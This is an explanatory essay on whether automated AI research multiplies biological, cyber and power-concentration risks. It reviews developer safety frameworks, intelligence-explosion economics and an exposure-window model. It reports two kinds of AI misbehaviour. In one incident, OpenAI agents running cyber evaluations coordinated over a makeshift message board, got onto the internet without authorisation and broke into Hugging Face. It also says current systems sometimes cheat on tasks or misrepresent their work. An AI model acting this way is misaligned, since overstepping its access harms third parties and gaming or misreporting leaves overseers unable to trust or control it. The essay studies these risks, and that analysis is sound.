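# Automated AI research as a multiplier of biological, cyber and power-concentration risks

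## What automated AI research is, and why it is said to multiply other risks

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do some or all of the work of developing better AI systems. Companies also call it AI R&D automation or AI self-improvement. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them, which was not true even a year earlier.

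Some researchers and AI companies argue that automating AI research will make AI progress much faster, and that faster progress will worsen several other dangers at once, above all biological weapons, cyberattacks and the concentration of power. On this view, automated research multiplies risks that have other causes, even if it harms no one directly.

### What AI research consists of

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. A training run adjusts these weights using large amounts of data to improve the model's outputs. The largest runs use data centres full of specialised chips and can take three months or more.

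The rest of the work happens before and after these runs. A researcher has an idea, such as a different arrangement of the network or a better way to generate practice problems, and an engineer turns it into code. A full training run for every idea would cost too much, so the team first tries each one in small experiments and estimates whether the gain will survive at full size, though these estimates are not always reliable. Ideas that pass go into the next large run. Afterwards, the staff train the model further on particular skills, test what it can do, and look for the faults behind any worse-than-expected results.

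Nearly all of this is software work, so Chan and colleagues focus on software. Better chips also speed up AI, but they take years of manufacturing and construction, whereas a company can use an improved model in the next round of research almost immediately.

Automation can enter at any of these points and to any degree. It ranges from a system that finishes a line of code for an engineer to one that does most of the job by choosing the idea, writing the code, running the experiment, reading the result and deciding what to try next. The leading companies are somewhere in between. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage in January 2025. It also reports that its systems completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from about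 1% earlier that year.

Chan and colleagues also cite a pipeline that generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference, though workshops sometimes apply laxer standards than the conferences. But they report that current systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, and that GPT-6, OpenAI's flagship, fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

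### The three risks

The biological risk is that AI systems help someone make and release a dangerous pathogen. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out the dangerous abilities the company tests for, describes two forms of this risk. In the first, AI enables a person with only basic technical training to make a known biological agent. In the second, it enables an expert to develop a new agent as dangerous as the worst known ones. OpenAI thinks the spread of the second ability could lead to millions of deaths, with few defences available.

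One fear in cybersecurity is that AI could increase the number of attacks, which the supply of skilled labour now limits. A model that can carry out a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target, or find exploitable flaws by itself, removes that limit. OpenAI also describes a more extreme case, in which a model finds and exploits previously unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems without human involvement. Defenders can use the same skills to find and repair flaws first, and Chan and colleagues think attack and defence could keep pace in cybersecurity because both are largely digital.

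*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) defines power centralization as the concentration of power and resources in the actors who own or control advanced AI. The actor could be a state, a company or a small group inside either, and it need not commit a crime or launch an attack. Governments and companies today depend on the cooperation of many people and face rivals of roughly comparable ability. A group with far better AI than anyone else might no longer need that cooperation and might be able to overpower its rivals.

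Alongside these risks, writers on the subject usually list the loss of human control over AI systems, where the AI system itself does the harm rather than a person using it. A small-scale example occurred in July 2026, after OpenAI had set roughly 1,200 of its agents to work separately on cyber evaluations. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorisation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

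### Terms from the developers' safety frameworks

Developers write documents called safety frameworks, which state in advance what the developers will do when a model becomes dangerous. Much of the vocabulary of the debate comes from these frameworks.

*Uplift* is how much more a person or group can do with an AI system than without it. Its size depends heavily on the baseline. For biological threats, OpenAI's baseline is unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses a world without generative AI, whereas the 2025 version measured one of its cyber thresholds against the AI tools of 2024. A new model that barely improves on the last one can therefore show large uplift against one baseline and almost none against another. The choice of baseline matters for any claim about acceleration, because faster progress can only add to the uplift that existing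 systems already give.

A *risk pathway* is a sequence of steps that ends in a particular severe harm, such as an engineered pandemic. OpenAI counts a harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Developers derive *capability thresholds* from these pathways, which are levels of ability at which their frameworks require stronger safeguards. Google identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then defines the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to follow them.

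*Internal deployment* is a developer's use of its own AI systems inside the company, often before or without public release. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes it as the stage between research in closed environments and public release, when employees use models for practical work. Automated research happens mostly at this stage, so a company could automate much of its research without outsiders seeing any of it. Google's rules reflect this. For a model that reaches a biological or cyber threshold, Google requires an assessment of deployment safeguards only before external release. For a model that reaches a threshold in machine-learning research, it also requires one before high-risk internal use, such as automating that research.

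### The history of the claim

In the mid-1960s the British mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that surpassed people at all such tasks would design better machines than people can. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". Researchers now use the phrase for AI compressing years of AI progress into months or less, and call it software-driven when it needs no additional hardware. The danger Good saw was that people might not be able to control such a machine. He thought it would be the last invention they needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

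The wider list of dangers came later, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), which argues against the view that everything depends on whether AI systems do what their makers intend. The efficiency of running a model at a given level of ability was improving about tenfold a year, and the stock of chips for running models was growing about 2.5-fold. Together, these would let the effective number of AI workers grow 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by less than 5%. Once AI systems contribute as much research as people do, total research effort would start to grow at close to the AI rate. The paper concludes that a century's worth of technological progress would probably follow in less than a decade. This estimate assumes that the trends of early 2025 continue until AI research effort matches human effort.

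To show why this would be dangerous, they imagine the developments of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into ten years. The Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. They point out that history would come out the same if everything sped up equally. But people would not think ten times faster, and many institutions would keep to fixed schedules, so the effect would be like holding technology at its old pace and letting people be awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Society would face new weapons of mass destruction, AI-enabled autocracy and other "grand challenges" in quick succession. Their claim is about technology in general, not just AI progress. They argue only that human decision-making would struggle to keep up, not that a faster pace would be worse overall than the ordinary one.

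In September 2026, Chan and 21 co-authors argued that AI systems are on track to automate most AI research within a few years, that this could set off an intelligence explosion, and that governments should prepare before it starts. The co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known researchers in deep learning, as well as Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

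They give three ways such an explosion would raise risk. Capabilities could grow faster than society can steer or adapt to them, bringing biological attacks, cyberattacks and other dangers sooner, with less time to prepare. As people take less part in the research, they could lose oversight of it and the expertise to notice that something has gone wrong. Existing checks on power could also fail, since they work only while no actor can vastly out-think and out-execute the others. A state might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and officials who automate state functions would need fewer people's consent to seize or consolidate power.

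The same article also gives reasons the danger may be smaller. AI systems might become superhuman in narrow fields such as mathematics long before they become superhuman in general, which would give society more time. Experiments, supply chains and regulation might slow technological progress even with superhuman AI. AI systems could also speed up safety research, and wide access to AI could help preserve the balance of power. The authors' range of employers suggests that the worry has spread widely within the field, but it isn't evidence that an explosion will happen, and they describe the existing evidence for one as preliminary and sometimes mixed.

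### How AI companies word the link

In February 2025 Google listed AI's ability to do machine-learning research as a misuse risk, alongside weapons and cyberattacks. It said that in the longer term this ability might worsen the risks in other domains if developers managed it badly. By April 2026 Google had moved it into a category with misalignment, the tendency of a system to act against its developers' intentions, and called it a possible "substantial cross-cutting risk factor" for several pathways to severe harm. A *risk factor* here is something that makes severe harm through other pathways more likely, whether or not it causes harm itself.

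Google's security recommendations follow the same reasoning. They use a scale from RAND, an American research organisation, on which higher levels protect a model's weights against more capable thieves. Google recommends a little more than level 2 for models that cross the biological or cyber thresholds, level 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress, and level 4 for one that can replace any of its teams working on AI capabilities. Google's reason is that a thief with enough computing power could use this last kind of model to quickly reach capabilities much more powerful than those in the other categories. It recommends lower levels for biological and cyber models partly because it expects the people who would gain most from help with biological weapons to be poor at stealing models, and expects automated defence to offset some of the harm from a stolen cyber model.

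In 2025 OpenAI put more emphasis on loss of control than on the multiplication of other risks. It named self-improvement as one of three categories to track, beside biological and chemical weapons and cybersecurity, and introduced it as a possible source of "new challenges for human control of AI systems". Under its most serious self-improvement threshold, OpenAI also warns that a major acceleration could increase the rate at which new capabilities and risks emerge, until its oversight practices could no longer identify and mitigate them. Loss of control is the only one of these risks it names.

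That text may soon change. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but no new version appears to have been published by early December. In September, OpenAI also mentioned work on a framework for safety practices in training, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The company has continued to emphasize control. *People must remain in control of the future*, an OpenAI post from late 2026, proposes limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and mentions the concentration of power mainly as something that commercial competition helps to prevent.

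*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic's threshold is met when AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. It also reports that Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it had met this threshold, based on the models it expects to have rather than the ones it has. Google's 2025 framework also gave a doubling as its example, measured against the years 2020 to 2024, but its 2026 framework refers only to substantial acceleration. OpenAI's most serious threshold is much higher, requiring either a superhuman research agent or a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Two companies can therefore both announce that research has "accelerated" and mean quite different things.

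Unlike biological and cyber risks, concentrated power has no capability threshold at Google or OpenAI, although Google's reference to "structural risks" could cover it. Saeri and colleagues coded public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies and found that weapons and cyberattacks were among the AI risks companies acknowledged most, while almost none acknowledged power centralization. A panel of 272 AI experts had placed power centralization among the risks with the most severe expected harm for 2025 to 2030. The sample excludes unlisted companies, including several developers of the most capable models.

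### The argument in four premises

Put together, these writings yield an argument with four premises:

1. Automating AI research greatly speeds up AI progress.
2. Faster AI progress raises each of the three risks by more than it helps the defence against it.
3. Much of each risk runs through this route, and would disappear if automated research did not accelerate progress.
4. Measures that act on automated research work across all three risks.

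The conclusion is that work on automated AI research addresses many risks at once.

MacAskill and Moorhouse, like Chan and colleagues, focus mostly on speed and the problems it would cause. Whether progress accelerates depends on how much diminishing returns, scarce computing power and slow training runs hold it back. Whether faster progress does net harm depends on which activities speed up. If AI finds software flaws ten times faster and engineers repair them ten times faster, attackers gain little. But a vaccine still has to be manufactured and administered, however quickly a computer designs it.

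The argument depends heavily on how much of each risk comes from automated research, but that question gets much less attention. Chan and colleagues write mostly of dangers that an explosion would "bring forward", which implies that many of them would come anyway. Earlier arrival can still be worse if it lengthens the time between a dangerous capability and an adequate defence. But dangers that existing models already pose would remain even if automated research stopped.

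A practical difficulty with the premise about measures is that a rule binding today's leading companies would not restrain developers outside its reach. Each risk also has its own remedies, such as screening DNA orders or patching software, which would compete with measures on automated research for money and attention. Someone could therefore accept that automated research will multiply the pace of AI progress and still prefer to spend the next dollar on vaccines, if most of the biological danger does not depend on that pace.

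## What it means for one development to multiply another risk

People who call automated research a "multiplier" of other risks can mean at least four different things. In the case of an AI-assisted attack that shuts down a national power grid, automated research might raise the probability that the attack ever happens, say from 5% to 10%. It might only bring the attack forward from 2035 to 2029. It might leave the grid's operators three years to prepare instead of nine. Or people may just have noticed that the AI systems best at AI research are also best at breaking into computers, because both require programming skill.

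Automated research can make a risk more likely, bring it about sooner or leave less time to prepare for it. Programming skill helps models both automate research and hack, so these two abilities rise together even though neither causes the other. A company that stopped automating its research might therefore still see its models get better at hacking.

An earlier attack is often also more likely to succeed, because there is less time to prepare for it. But if the attack and the repairs to the grid both move forward by six years, the probability stays the same. Forecasts with a fixed date don't distinguish between an earlier attack and a more likely one. Someone who expects a 10% chance of an attack in 2035, and then learns that it would come in 2029 instead, has to raise the chance of an attack "by 2030" from zero to 10%, even though the attack is no more likely to happen eventually.

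### Risk factors and direct causes

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, defined the idea more precisely in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about existential catastrophe. He uses that term for the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, for example through extinction. The online reference entry *Existential risk factor* summarises his definition of an existential risk factor as anything that increases the probability of such a catastrophe. A security factor lowers that probability. Google uses "risk factor" more broadly, to cover severe harms short of existential catastrophe.

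A direct cause, such as a large enough asteroid, can bring about the catastrophe by itself, while a risk factor works through other causes. Ord's main example of a risk factor is war between great powers. In a podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *#72*, he suggested measuring how much such a factor matters by estimating how far the total existential risk would fall if great-power war were ruled out for the next century. He guessed that it would fall by about a tenth, because countries would cooperate more and build fewer weapons. He put the total risk at one in six, so the reduction would be about one in sixty, far more than the risk from asteroids.

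These are rough personal estimates, but the method puts risks and risk factors on the same scale. Here, the button would stop automated research from accelerating AI progress, and the resulting fall in each risk would be the share attributable to automated research.

Shares of this kind can add up to more than 100%, because one catastrophe can depend on several factors. If a catastrophe requires both a war and a new weapon, removing either one would prevent it, so each has a share of 100%. Likewise, even if automated research accounted for half of the biological risk, other measures could still prevent more than half of it.

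A large multiplier on a small risk may add very little. Ord puts the chance that a natural pandemic causes extinction in the next century at about 1 in 10,000, and the chance for an engineered pandemic at about 1 in 30. Doubling the natural risk would add a hundredth of a percentage point. Raising the engineered risk by a tenth would add a third of a percentage point, over 30 times as much.

Ord thinks the concept is easy to misuse. Many things people already value, such as better education, may count as security factors. He worries that people concerned about catastrophe will drift towards popular causes where one more person makes little difference. So even if automated research raises several risks, working on it may not be the best way to reduce them.

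In Ord's account, one factor increases several risks. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, instead describes several harms from AI, such as disinformation, cyberattacks and unemployment, that make one another worse until they do far more damage together than they would have done separately. Bales assumes that change stays slow enough for people to keep up with it and that no single actor dominates the world. This danger therefore doesn't require an intelligence explosion, and preventing one would probably leave much of the danger in place.

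### Shared skill as a confounder

An online discussion, *On the difference between x-risks and x-risk factors* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), contains an objection to the whole distinction. If war makes a pandemic more likely, then news of a pandemic also makes it more likely that there is a war. In symbols, P(X | Y) > P(X) exactly when P(Y | X) > P(Y). Probabilities alone therefore can't show which event is the cause and which is the effect. A reply draws on Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causation, and defines a cause as something a person could manipulate in order to change something else. Ord's button tests for causes in this sense.

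Suppose that every new model is better than the last at both AI research and finding flaws in software. Automated research might have produced this pattern by speeding up the development of hacking ability. But the pattern would look the same if companies had trained their models to program well because customers pay for it. Programming skill would then be a confounder, a common cause of both improvements, and hacking ability would keep rising as before if automated research stopped.

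Chan and colleagues run into the same problem when they discuss the returns to research effort, the number that determines whether AI progress would accelerate once AI does all the research. Software improved while computing power grew over the years the data cover, so some of the progress that researchers credit to better software may have depended on the extra computing power. That would make their estimates of the returns too high.

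Biological, cyber and research abilities probably share skills besides programming. Google expects any assessment of its models' risks to involve "cross-cutting capabilities" such as agency, tool use, reasoning and scientific understanding. All three abilities plausibly draw on these, but Google does not quantify how much in its framework. It would be useful to compare developers whose models program equally well but who automate their research to different degrees.

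Both explanations can be true at once. Automated research may speed up the growth of programming skill, and it would then be responsible for part of the rise in hacking ability, but only for gains beyond what human researchers would have produced over the same period.

### A model of the exposure window

Where automated research really does speed things up, a simple model shows how its effect on a risk can go either way.

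Suppose that a dangerous capability is *a* years of AI progress away at today's pace. The defence against it needs *c* years of work that AI can speed up, such as design and analysis, and *w* years of real-world work that AI cannot speed up, such as construction and distribution. If AI makes everything it can help with run *s* times faster, the capability arrives after *a/s* years and the defence is ready after *w + c/s* years. The exposure window is the difference between them:

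exposure window = *w + c/s − a/s*

A negative window means that the defence is ready first.

The *w* in this formula stands for the kind of delay that worries MacAskill and Moorhouse in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. In their small example from the COVID pandemic, American regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the law requires at least 15 days' public notice, which better AI would not have shortened.

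The table uses made-up numbers to show how the model behaves.

| Illustrative defence | Today's pace (*s* = 1) | Twice the pace (*s* = 2) | Four times the pace (*s* = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow to build (*a* = 6, *c* = 2, *w* = 3) | 1 year early | 1 year late | 2 years late |
| Fully digital (*a* = 6, *c* = 2, *w* = 0) | 4 years early | 2 years early | 1 year early |
| Heavy on research (*a* = 2, *c* = 4, *w* = 0.5) | 2.5 years late | 1.5 years late | 1 year late |

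At today's pace, the slow-to-build defence is ready in year five and the capability arrives in year six. At four times the pace, the capability arrives after eighteen months. The design work takes six months, but construction still takes three years, so the defence comes two years late. Progress only a third faster than today's would be enough to eliminate the defence's one-year lead.

The fully digital defence stays ahead at every speed, though its lead falls from four years to one. The research-heavy defence starts behind, but acceleration helps it catch up because the defence has more work that AI can speed up than the capability does.

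The formula can be rearranged as *w − (a − c)/s*. If the capability needs more AI progress than the defence needs AI-assisted work (*a* greater than *c*), acceleration lengthens the window or reduces the lead. If it needs less, acceleration shortens the window. If the two are equal, the window is *w* at any speed. At very high speeds the window approaches *w* regardless of *a* and *c*, so almost all of the exposure comes from the real-world work. For dangers that current models already pose, *a* is zero, so on this model automated research could shorten society's exposure but not lengthen it.

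If each year of exposure also carries a 5% chance of disaster, a fourfold acceleration raises the total chance from zero to about 10% for the slow-to-build defence, leaves it at zero for the fully digital one, and lowers it from 12% to 5% for the research-heavy one. The effect depends on how far away the capability is, how much of the defensive work AI can do, how long the rest takes and how large the speed-up is. It looks quite different for vaccines and for software repairs.

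A shorter window may be worse if AI advances further during it. At four times the pace, the research-heavy defence leaves one year of exposure instead of two and a half, but that year contains as much AI progress as four years at today's pace. Attackers would therefore have better tools by the end of the shorter window than by the end of the original one. If this made each year of exposure more than about two and a half times as dangerous, the shorter window would carry the greater risk.

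### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that defenders start work today, but they may well wait until the danger is obvious. Chan and colleagues warn that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to establish, so they would come too late if nobody began until the capability had arrived. If defenders wait that long, the window becomes *w + c/s*. The slow-to-build defence would then arrive five years after the capability at today's pace and three and a half years after it at four times the pace, so acceleration would actually shorten the exposure.

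This result complicates the multiplier argument. In the model, acceleration does harm only by taking away time that people would have used to prepare, so the argument is strongest for a society that would prepare well given a few more years. The result also gives a reason to start early, since at four times the pace, beginning preparations today instead of waiting cuts the exposure from three and a half years to two.

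Using one speed-up for both sides also simplifies. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up mathematics, computer science and computational biology more than fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development. A commenter in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* cites an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, that work on unsafe AI is easier to divide among many workers than work on safe AI. If he is right, a sudden supply of millions of AI researchers would speed up work on unsafe AI more than work on safe AI.

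A capability also does not reach attackers the moment a company develops it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that developers may delay deployment until better controls are ready, and that existing restrictions may already cover a model's new behaviour. Protection can therefore keep up even when new capabilities arrive faster than society responds to them. Whether it does depends partly on the size of each change, since ten small upgrades in a year might strain a safeguard less than one big one. It also depends on the initial safety margin and on how much each response improves control.

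Ability also leads to harm only if someone wants to cause it. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord agrees that the rarity of terrible attacks is some evidence that few people are motivated to carry them out, or that society stops them early. But few people have had the means, and he thinks we could infer very little from this record about what would happen if a thousand or a million times as many people had them. The 5% annual chance in the example above stands in for all of this, and it is probably the hardest number in the model to estimate.

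Finally, a defence may exist without anybody using it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a "patch lag" in critical infrastructure, where operators leave software unrepaired for years or even decades because some systems have to run without interruption, some depend on an old version of a program, and some use software whose developer has gone out of business. Chan and colleagues also allow that human procedures could slow defenders even in cybersecurity. So a defence that looks fully digital may still have a large *w*. If installation takes two years, the fully digital defence in the table is two years early at today's pace but one year late at four times the pace.

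### Whether bringing a harm forward makes it worse

If acceleration changes only the date of a catastrophe, it makes no difference to someone who cares only about whether the catastrophe ever happens. *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* illustrates this with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's picture of invention as drawing balls from an urn, in which a black ball stands for a technology that destroys civilisation. Drawing faster brings the black ball sooner but doesn't add black balls to the urn.

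A disaster in 2029 instead of 2035 takes six more years of life from the people it kills, so earlier harm is worse in itself. But this is a smaller claim than saying the risk has doubled, and the same acceleration would also bring benefits forward. A medicine that arrives six years sooner saves the people who would have died waiting for it.

Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, tries to quantify this trade-off with an economic model that compares the gains in health and income from faster science with the harm from dangerous biotechnology arriving sooner. The gains exceed the harm as long as the new dangers raise annual mortality by less than roughly 0.15% and none of them could end civilisation. If civilisation-ending disasters are possible, the answer depends largely on how likely they are and how much one values the distant future.

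Clancy also shows how making a danger arrive earlier can make an attack more likely. He imagines a philanthropist whose grants speed up ordinary science, including a discovery that lets individuals make new biological weapons. AI is advancing on its own schedule and may soon produce a defence. Without the grants, the defence might have come first and the attack might never have happened. The grants speed up only the danger, whereas automated AI research would also speed up the AI progress that leads to the defence. The comparison therefore holds only if work that AI can't do delays the defence.

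Delaying advanced AI has risks of its own. Researchers distinguish between state risk and transition risk (Goff, 2025). State risk applies every year that society stays at a given level of technology, as with the danger of nuclear war while large arsenals exist. Transition risk comes from inventing something new and disappears once the technology is established. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), which calls transition risk "step risk", argues that delaying advanced AI by another year might lower total risk by giving safety researchers more time. But each extra year of safety work probably achieves less than the last, and some other dangerous technology could appear at any time, so at some point further delay would do more harm than good.

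The economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner go further and argue that faster technological progress usually makes humanity safer in the long run. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), they accept that acceleration may raise the risk in each period for a while, but argue that society then spends less time at each dangerous level of technology and, as it gets richer, becomes willing to give up more for safety. They find exceptions mainly where policy fails very badly or acceleration itself adds to the danger. According to a newer abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". Goff notes that acceleration may lower civilisation's life expectancy even when it improves the chance of long-term survival.

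The 2024 result concerns acceleration that affects all sectors equally. Automated research would speed up AI first, while factories, regulators and courts would follow much more slowly, if at all. So the result weakens the general idea that faster progress is more dangerous, but it doesn't show that this kind of acceleration is safe.

Acceleration can also raise transition risk without adding any new danger. According to a passage from the paper quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), bringing dangerous experiments forward leaves the cumulative risk unchanged unless the hazard is "strictly convex" in the rate of experimentation, meaning that doubling the number of experiments in a year more than doubles the danger in that year. Suppose a society has twenty risky experiments to get through. At one a year, with a 1% chance of disaster each year, the total risk is about 18%. If two a year raise the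 annual chance to 4%, the society finishes in ten years but faces a total risk of about 34%. Risk might rise disproportionately like this if the same few people had to supervise all the experiments, or if, as MacAskill and Moorhouse fear, leaders had to make several irreversible decisions in the time they would normally take over one.

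## From automated research to faster AI progress

The speed-up from AI was an assumption in the exposure-window model. Whether and how much automated research would speed up AI progress depends on a feedback loop between AI systems and the research that improves them.

### The feedback loop

The loop begins when AI systems take over work from human researchers, which effectively gives an AI company more researchers. The systems find better algorithms, produce better training data and make models that need less computing power to run. The next model is then better at research, or the company can run more copies of it on the same chips, so the next round of research starts with more labour than the last.

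This workforce could be far larger than the thousands of researchers the leading companies now employ. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. In one benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is off by a factor of ten in either direction. This assumes that a system as good as a human expert would need about as much computing power as today's systems, which may be too optimistic.

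Many technologies help to improve themselves. Engineers use computers to design better chips, for example, but this feedback loop is weak because people still do much of the work. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when such a loop becomes a *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI progress keeps speeding up without any growth in human labour or computing power. They split the loop into links and measure how much a 1% increase in each link's input raises its output. The strength of the loop is the product of these numbers, so one weak link can stall it. If better algorithms make a model much more capable, but the research team spends most of its time waiting for experiments to finish, the extra capability adds little to the next round.

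On this analysis, the intelligence explosion that I. J. Good predicted might not happen even if AI research is fully automated, because the difficulty of finding new ideas could grow faster than the AI workforce.

### When progress accelerates

To compare these two forces, Chan and colleagues use a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

*dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ*

Here *A* is the quality of AI software, *dA/dt* is how fast it improves, and *E* is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers contribute. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is lower, progress less than doubles because some researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas become harder to find as the software improves.

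Now suppose that AI does all the research and the stock of chips stays fixed. If the software becomes twice as efficient to run, the company can run twice as many AI researchers, so *E* rises in proportion to *A*. Improvements may instead make each AI researcher more capable. Chan and colleagues assume that this raises *E* in proportion too, though they call the assumption potentially questionable. Replacing *E* with a multiple of *A*, and dividing both sides by *A*, gives the growth rate of the software:

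*growth rate = c × A^(λ−β)*

where *c* is a constant. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves. If it is smaller, the growth rate falls and progress fades. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research effort, *r*, so progress accelerates when *r* is above 1.

*Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) uses a simpler equation, in which research ability improves in direct proportion to its current level. This produces exponential growth and corresponds to an *r* of 1. But AI progress is already roughly exponential. Lermen notes that the computing power available to AI companies doubles about every seven months and the efficiency of algorithms about every eight, so the two multiplied together double every 3.7 months. Automated research could raise that growth rate without making it keep rising.

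In Chan and colleagues' worked example, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. These are averages of central estimates that Ho and Whitfill, writing for the research group Epoch AI, made for three subfields of AI research. λ exceeds β by 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76% as long. Software improvements currently double training efficiency about every 4.5 months. At that starting pace, the second doubling takes about 3.4 months and the third 2.6. After about 17 months, progress is ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks.

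The example is conservative in that it starts from today's pace, with no sudden jump when millions of AI researchers join a staff of thousands. But a λ of 1.40 looks high. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast, whereas *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) presents the standard version of the equation with a λ of at most 1. The table shows the result with the same first doubling when λ is 1.

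| λ | β | *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 (worked example) | 76% | 17 months |
| 1.00 | 0.53 | 1.90 | 72% | 14 months |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 82% | 23 months |
| 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.20 | 89% | 37 months |
| 1.00 | 1.25 | 0.80 | 119% | Never |

With the same *r* as in the worked example, progress now reaches the tenfold pace six months later. So *r* determines whether progress accelerates, but doesn't by itself determine how quickly. With λ at 1, varying *r* across its central estimates, from 1.2 to 1.9, moves the date by almost two years.

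### How uncertain the estimates are

The 90% intervals that Chan and colleagues report around those central estimates are much wider, at 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21 for the three subfields. Only the last lies entirely above 1. With λ at 1, each doubling would take about three times as long as the one before if *r* were 0.38, and about 62% as long if *r* were 3.21. Ho and Whitfill themselves describe the data and assumptions behind the debate as "shakier than most people realize".

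The true value could be lower, partly because gains from better software are hard to separate from gains from growing computing power. Some software improvements help much only at large scale. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, gives large gains with a lot of computing power but relatively small ones with little. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithms for the first stage of training improved 2.5-fold a year at the scale of the largest models but only 1.5-fold at small scale. In an extreme case, a better algorithm would be useless until a company had bought enough chips to exploit it, so automated research on a fixed stock of chips would stall.

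They also offer an explanation that is more hopeful for anyone who wants faster progress. Researchers may have looked for algorithms that work well at large scale because they knew computing power was growing. If it stopped growing, they might look for and find different algorithms.

The true value could also be higher. Most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run and better software for using tools. They may also undercount gains in ability, since even a huge number of mediocre researchers may be unable to do the work of one genius. Other errors could make the estimates either too high or too low. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the authors who had published in each subfield, which misses ideas borrowed from neighbouring fields. Researchers have tested these equations mostly on technologies that improve by a few percent a year, so nobody knows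 whether they hold for millions of AI researchers.

Ord's more basic doubt is that economists can measure returns only over past progress, but whether growth eventually explodes depends on returns at levels nobody has reached. He still counts returns above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion, and he would also look at how the returns have been changing.

### Computing power for experiments

Researchers need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Millions of automated researchers sharing the same chips might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

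Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far labour can replace computing power. They fitted two versions of an economic formula for substitution between inputs to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The result depends on whether experiments must grow along with the largest training runs. If they must, Chan and colleagues read the limited data as ruling out a software-driven intelligence explosion. More efficient algorithms wouldn't remove the compute bottleneck by themselves, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and training runs in the same proportion.

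It is unclear whether experiments have to grow in this way. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at the largest scale, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and AI systems might find better ways to do so. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest companies could give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power or, much more cheaply, ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the staff or twice the chips.

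Even if computing power holds research back, progress may still speed up a lot before it reaches the limit. The essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses the same kind of formula. Its key parameter, ρ (rho), is 1 when labour can fully replace computing power and negative when each limits the other. At ρ = −0.2, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would make software progress at most about 30 times as fast. This assumes that labour and computing power start with equal weight, which makes the ceiling 2^(−1/ρ), or 32. At ρ = −1, the ceiling would be only twofold. In the exposure-window model, speed-ups of two to four times were enough to turn an early defence into a late one, so a ceiling of 30 would offer little protection.

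A machine-written forum summary of Ho and Whitfill's article *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives a much less explosive result. It assigns computing power about two-thirds of the weight in research effort, so adding AI researchers without adding chips expands only the remaining third. This cuts the returns about threefold, to below 1. With these weights, research labour would have to grow eightfold to double research effort.

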